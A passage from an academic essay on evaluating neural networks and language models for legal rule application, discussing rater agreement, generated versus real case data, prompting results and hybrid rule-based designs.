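Two of the three prompts did no better than always giving the same answer, and the third beat it by one case. Thoroughness barely correlated with reaching the right decision (0.08), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest correlation. By our own calculation, the 60 rated answers put the correlation between about −0.2 and 0.3, and the range should be wider because the answers come from only 22 cases.

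The students' ratings of thoroughness were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but their alpha was only 0.09. Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all the ratings were high, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The low alpha is therefore not good evidence of strong disagreement, nor is the 87 percent good evidence that the students shared a standard. Better evidence of a shared standard is that all three students ranked the prompts in the same order.

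The clearest disagreement is between judges. Applicants must exhaust the remedies in their own country before going to the European Court, so when it finds a violation, it has often assessed the case differently from the national courts. One case in the study concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. A lower Turkish court found the interference unlawful, but the Turkish Constitutional Court overturned that finding. The European Court then accepted that the interference had a legal basis, because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4, which had not seen the parties' submissions, leaned towards calling the interference unlawful in one of its answers, which matches the lower court's view but not the European Court's reasoning. To mark that answer wrong, a researcher has to choose which judges to follow, which is never necessary with a written rule.

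### The point of learning a known rule

Prakken observes that programs with hand-written legal rules would score perfectly on formalised versions of the rule-application tasks that researchers give language models. A network trained on a known rule therefore has no use as a product.

The generated domain is used to test the learning method, just as a laboratory may test a new thermometer in melting ice even though its temperature is already known. The trained network can be discarded afterwards.

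A learner that works on one kind of data may not work on another. Bench-Capon made this point about the early successes of neural networks in recognising speech and handwriting, where the inputs are all of one kind and contribute to the answer in broadly similar ways. Legal features are of many kinds, and one can change the meaning of another, as the type of patient does with distance. He therefore warned against expecting the same success in law. The warning applies equally to moving from a rule with six tidy conditions to an entire statute.

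Results on Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial, give some idea of how much performance can differ between generated and real cases. Steging and colleagues generated Article 6 cases with 32 yes-or-no features, and their networks labelled almost all new generated cases correctly. On real Article 6 cases, the classifier of Namazov and colleagues had an F1 of 0.76. The studies differ in their models, data and source of labels, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap. But the generated cases came with the 32 answers filled in, while anyone who reads a real file has to answer similar questions before applying a rule.

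A failure on clean, generated data predicts results on messy, real data more reliably than a success does, but only if the cause of the failure is also present in the real data. The benefit networks missed conditions mainly because too few training cases isolated them. If 20 percent of real refusals were due to a single failed condition, networks trained on real claims might do better than those trained on multiple-failure sets. Someone with real data can check whether the same explanation applies there.

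For language models, the wording of a generated rule also matters. Prakken describes an experiment by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-3, now a very old model, correctly answered between 38 and 74 percent of questions about US tax law, depending on the prompt. It did worse on simple invented statutes written with meaningless terms. A score on invented terms may understate how well a model handles familiar law, where it can use what it learned in training.

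### Between a known rule and none

Researchers who know only one necessary condition of a rule can still test some things on real data, because they know the label of every case that fails that condition. A benefits office could take the files of people who received the benefit, change each person's age to 20, which makes them ineligible, and check that the model now refuses them all. A pass would show that the model responds to age, but not whether the cut-off is in the right place or whether the model has missed some other condition. This fits Bench-Capon's view that a trained network may help to evaluate and refine hypotheses about a domain, but is less useful for forming them.

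A researcher can also apply a known rule to real data by keeping the real cases and replacing their labels. In the benefit example, the researcher would take the recorded ages, contributions and distances of real claimants and label each claim by the six written conditions instead of by the official's decision. The mix of cases and the links between features would then be real, including links that a generator leaves out, such as one between age and capital. The labels would be free of officials' mistakes, and the researcher could run every test in the earlier sections.

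If a network missed the planted distance condition, there would be little reason to trust it to find an equally subtle condition in the officials' own decisions. If it found the planted one, the result would show that a network can learn such a condition from this kind of data, but not which rule the officials had followed, because the data would no longer contain their decisions.

In a hybrid system, the network does not have to learn the rule. In Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's approach to human rights cases, a learned model identifies the legal factors present in the text, and a model of the law written by people derives the outcome from them. Prakken suggests a similar design, in which a language model translates between the user's words and the formal language of a rule-based program.

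A milder version leaves the whole task to the language model but spells out the rule in the prompt. Servantez and colleagues, whose work Prakken reviews, used an example to show models how to split a rule into its conditions, answer each one separately and combine the answers with a logical formula. GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent with this prompt and 86.3 percent with the least successful one. The rules were simpler than most real ones and needed only a single step.

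In a hybrid, nobody has to test whether the network has learned the rule, but the learned part can still make mistakes. Suppose a violation requires five issues to be true, and the learned part judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would get all five right in only 77 percent of the cases where there was a violation (our own arithmetic). The researcher can see which issue the system got wrong and test that part separately. Some of those tests will again have no agreed answers, because judges themselves disagree about questions such as whether a trial was fair or some conduct was improper.
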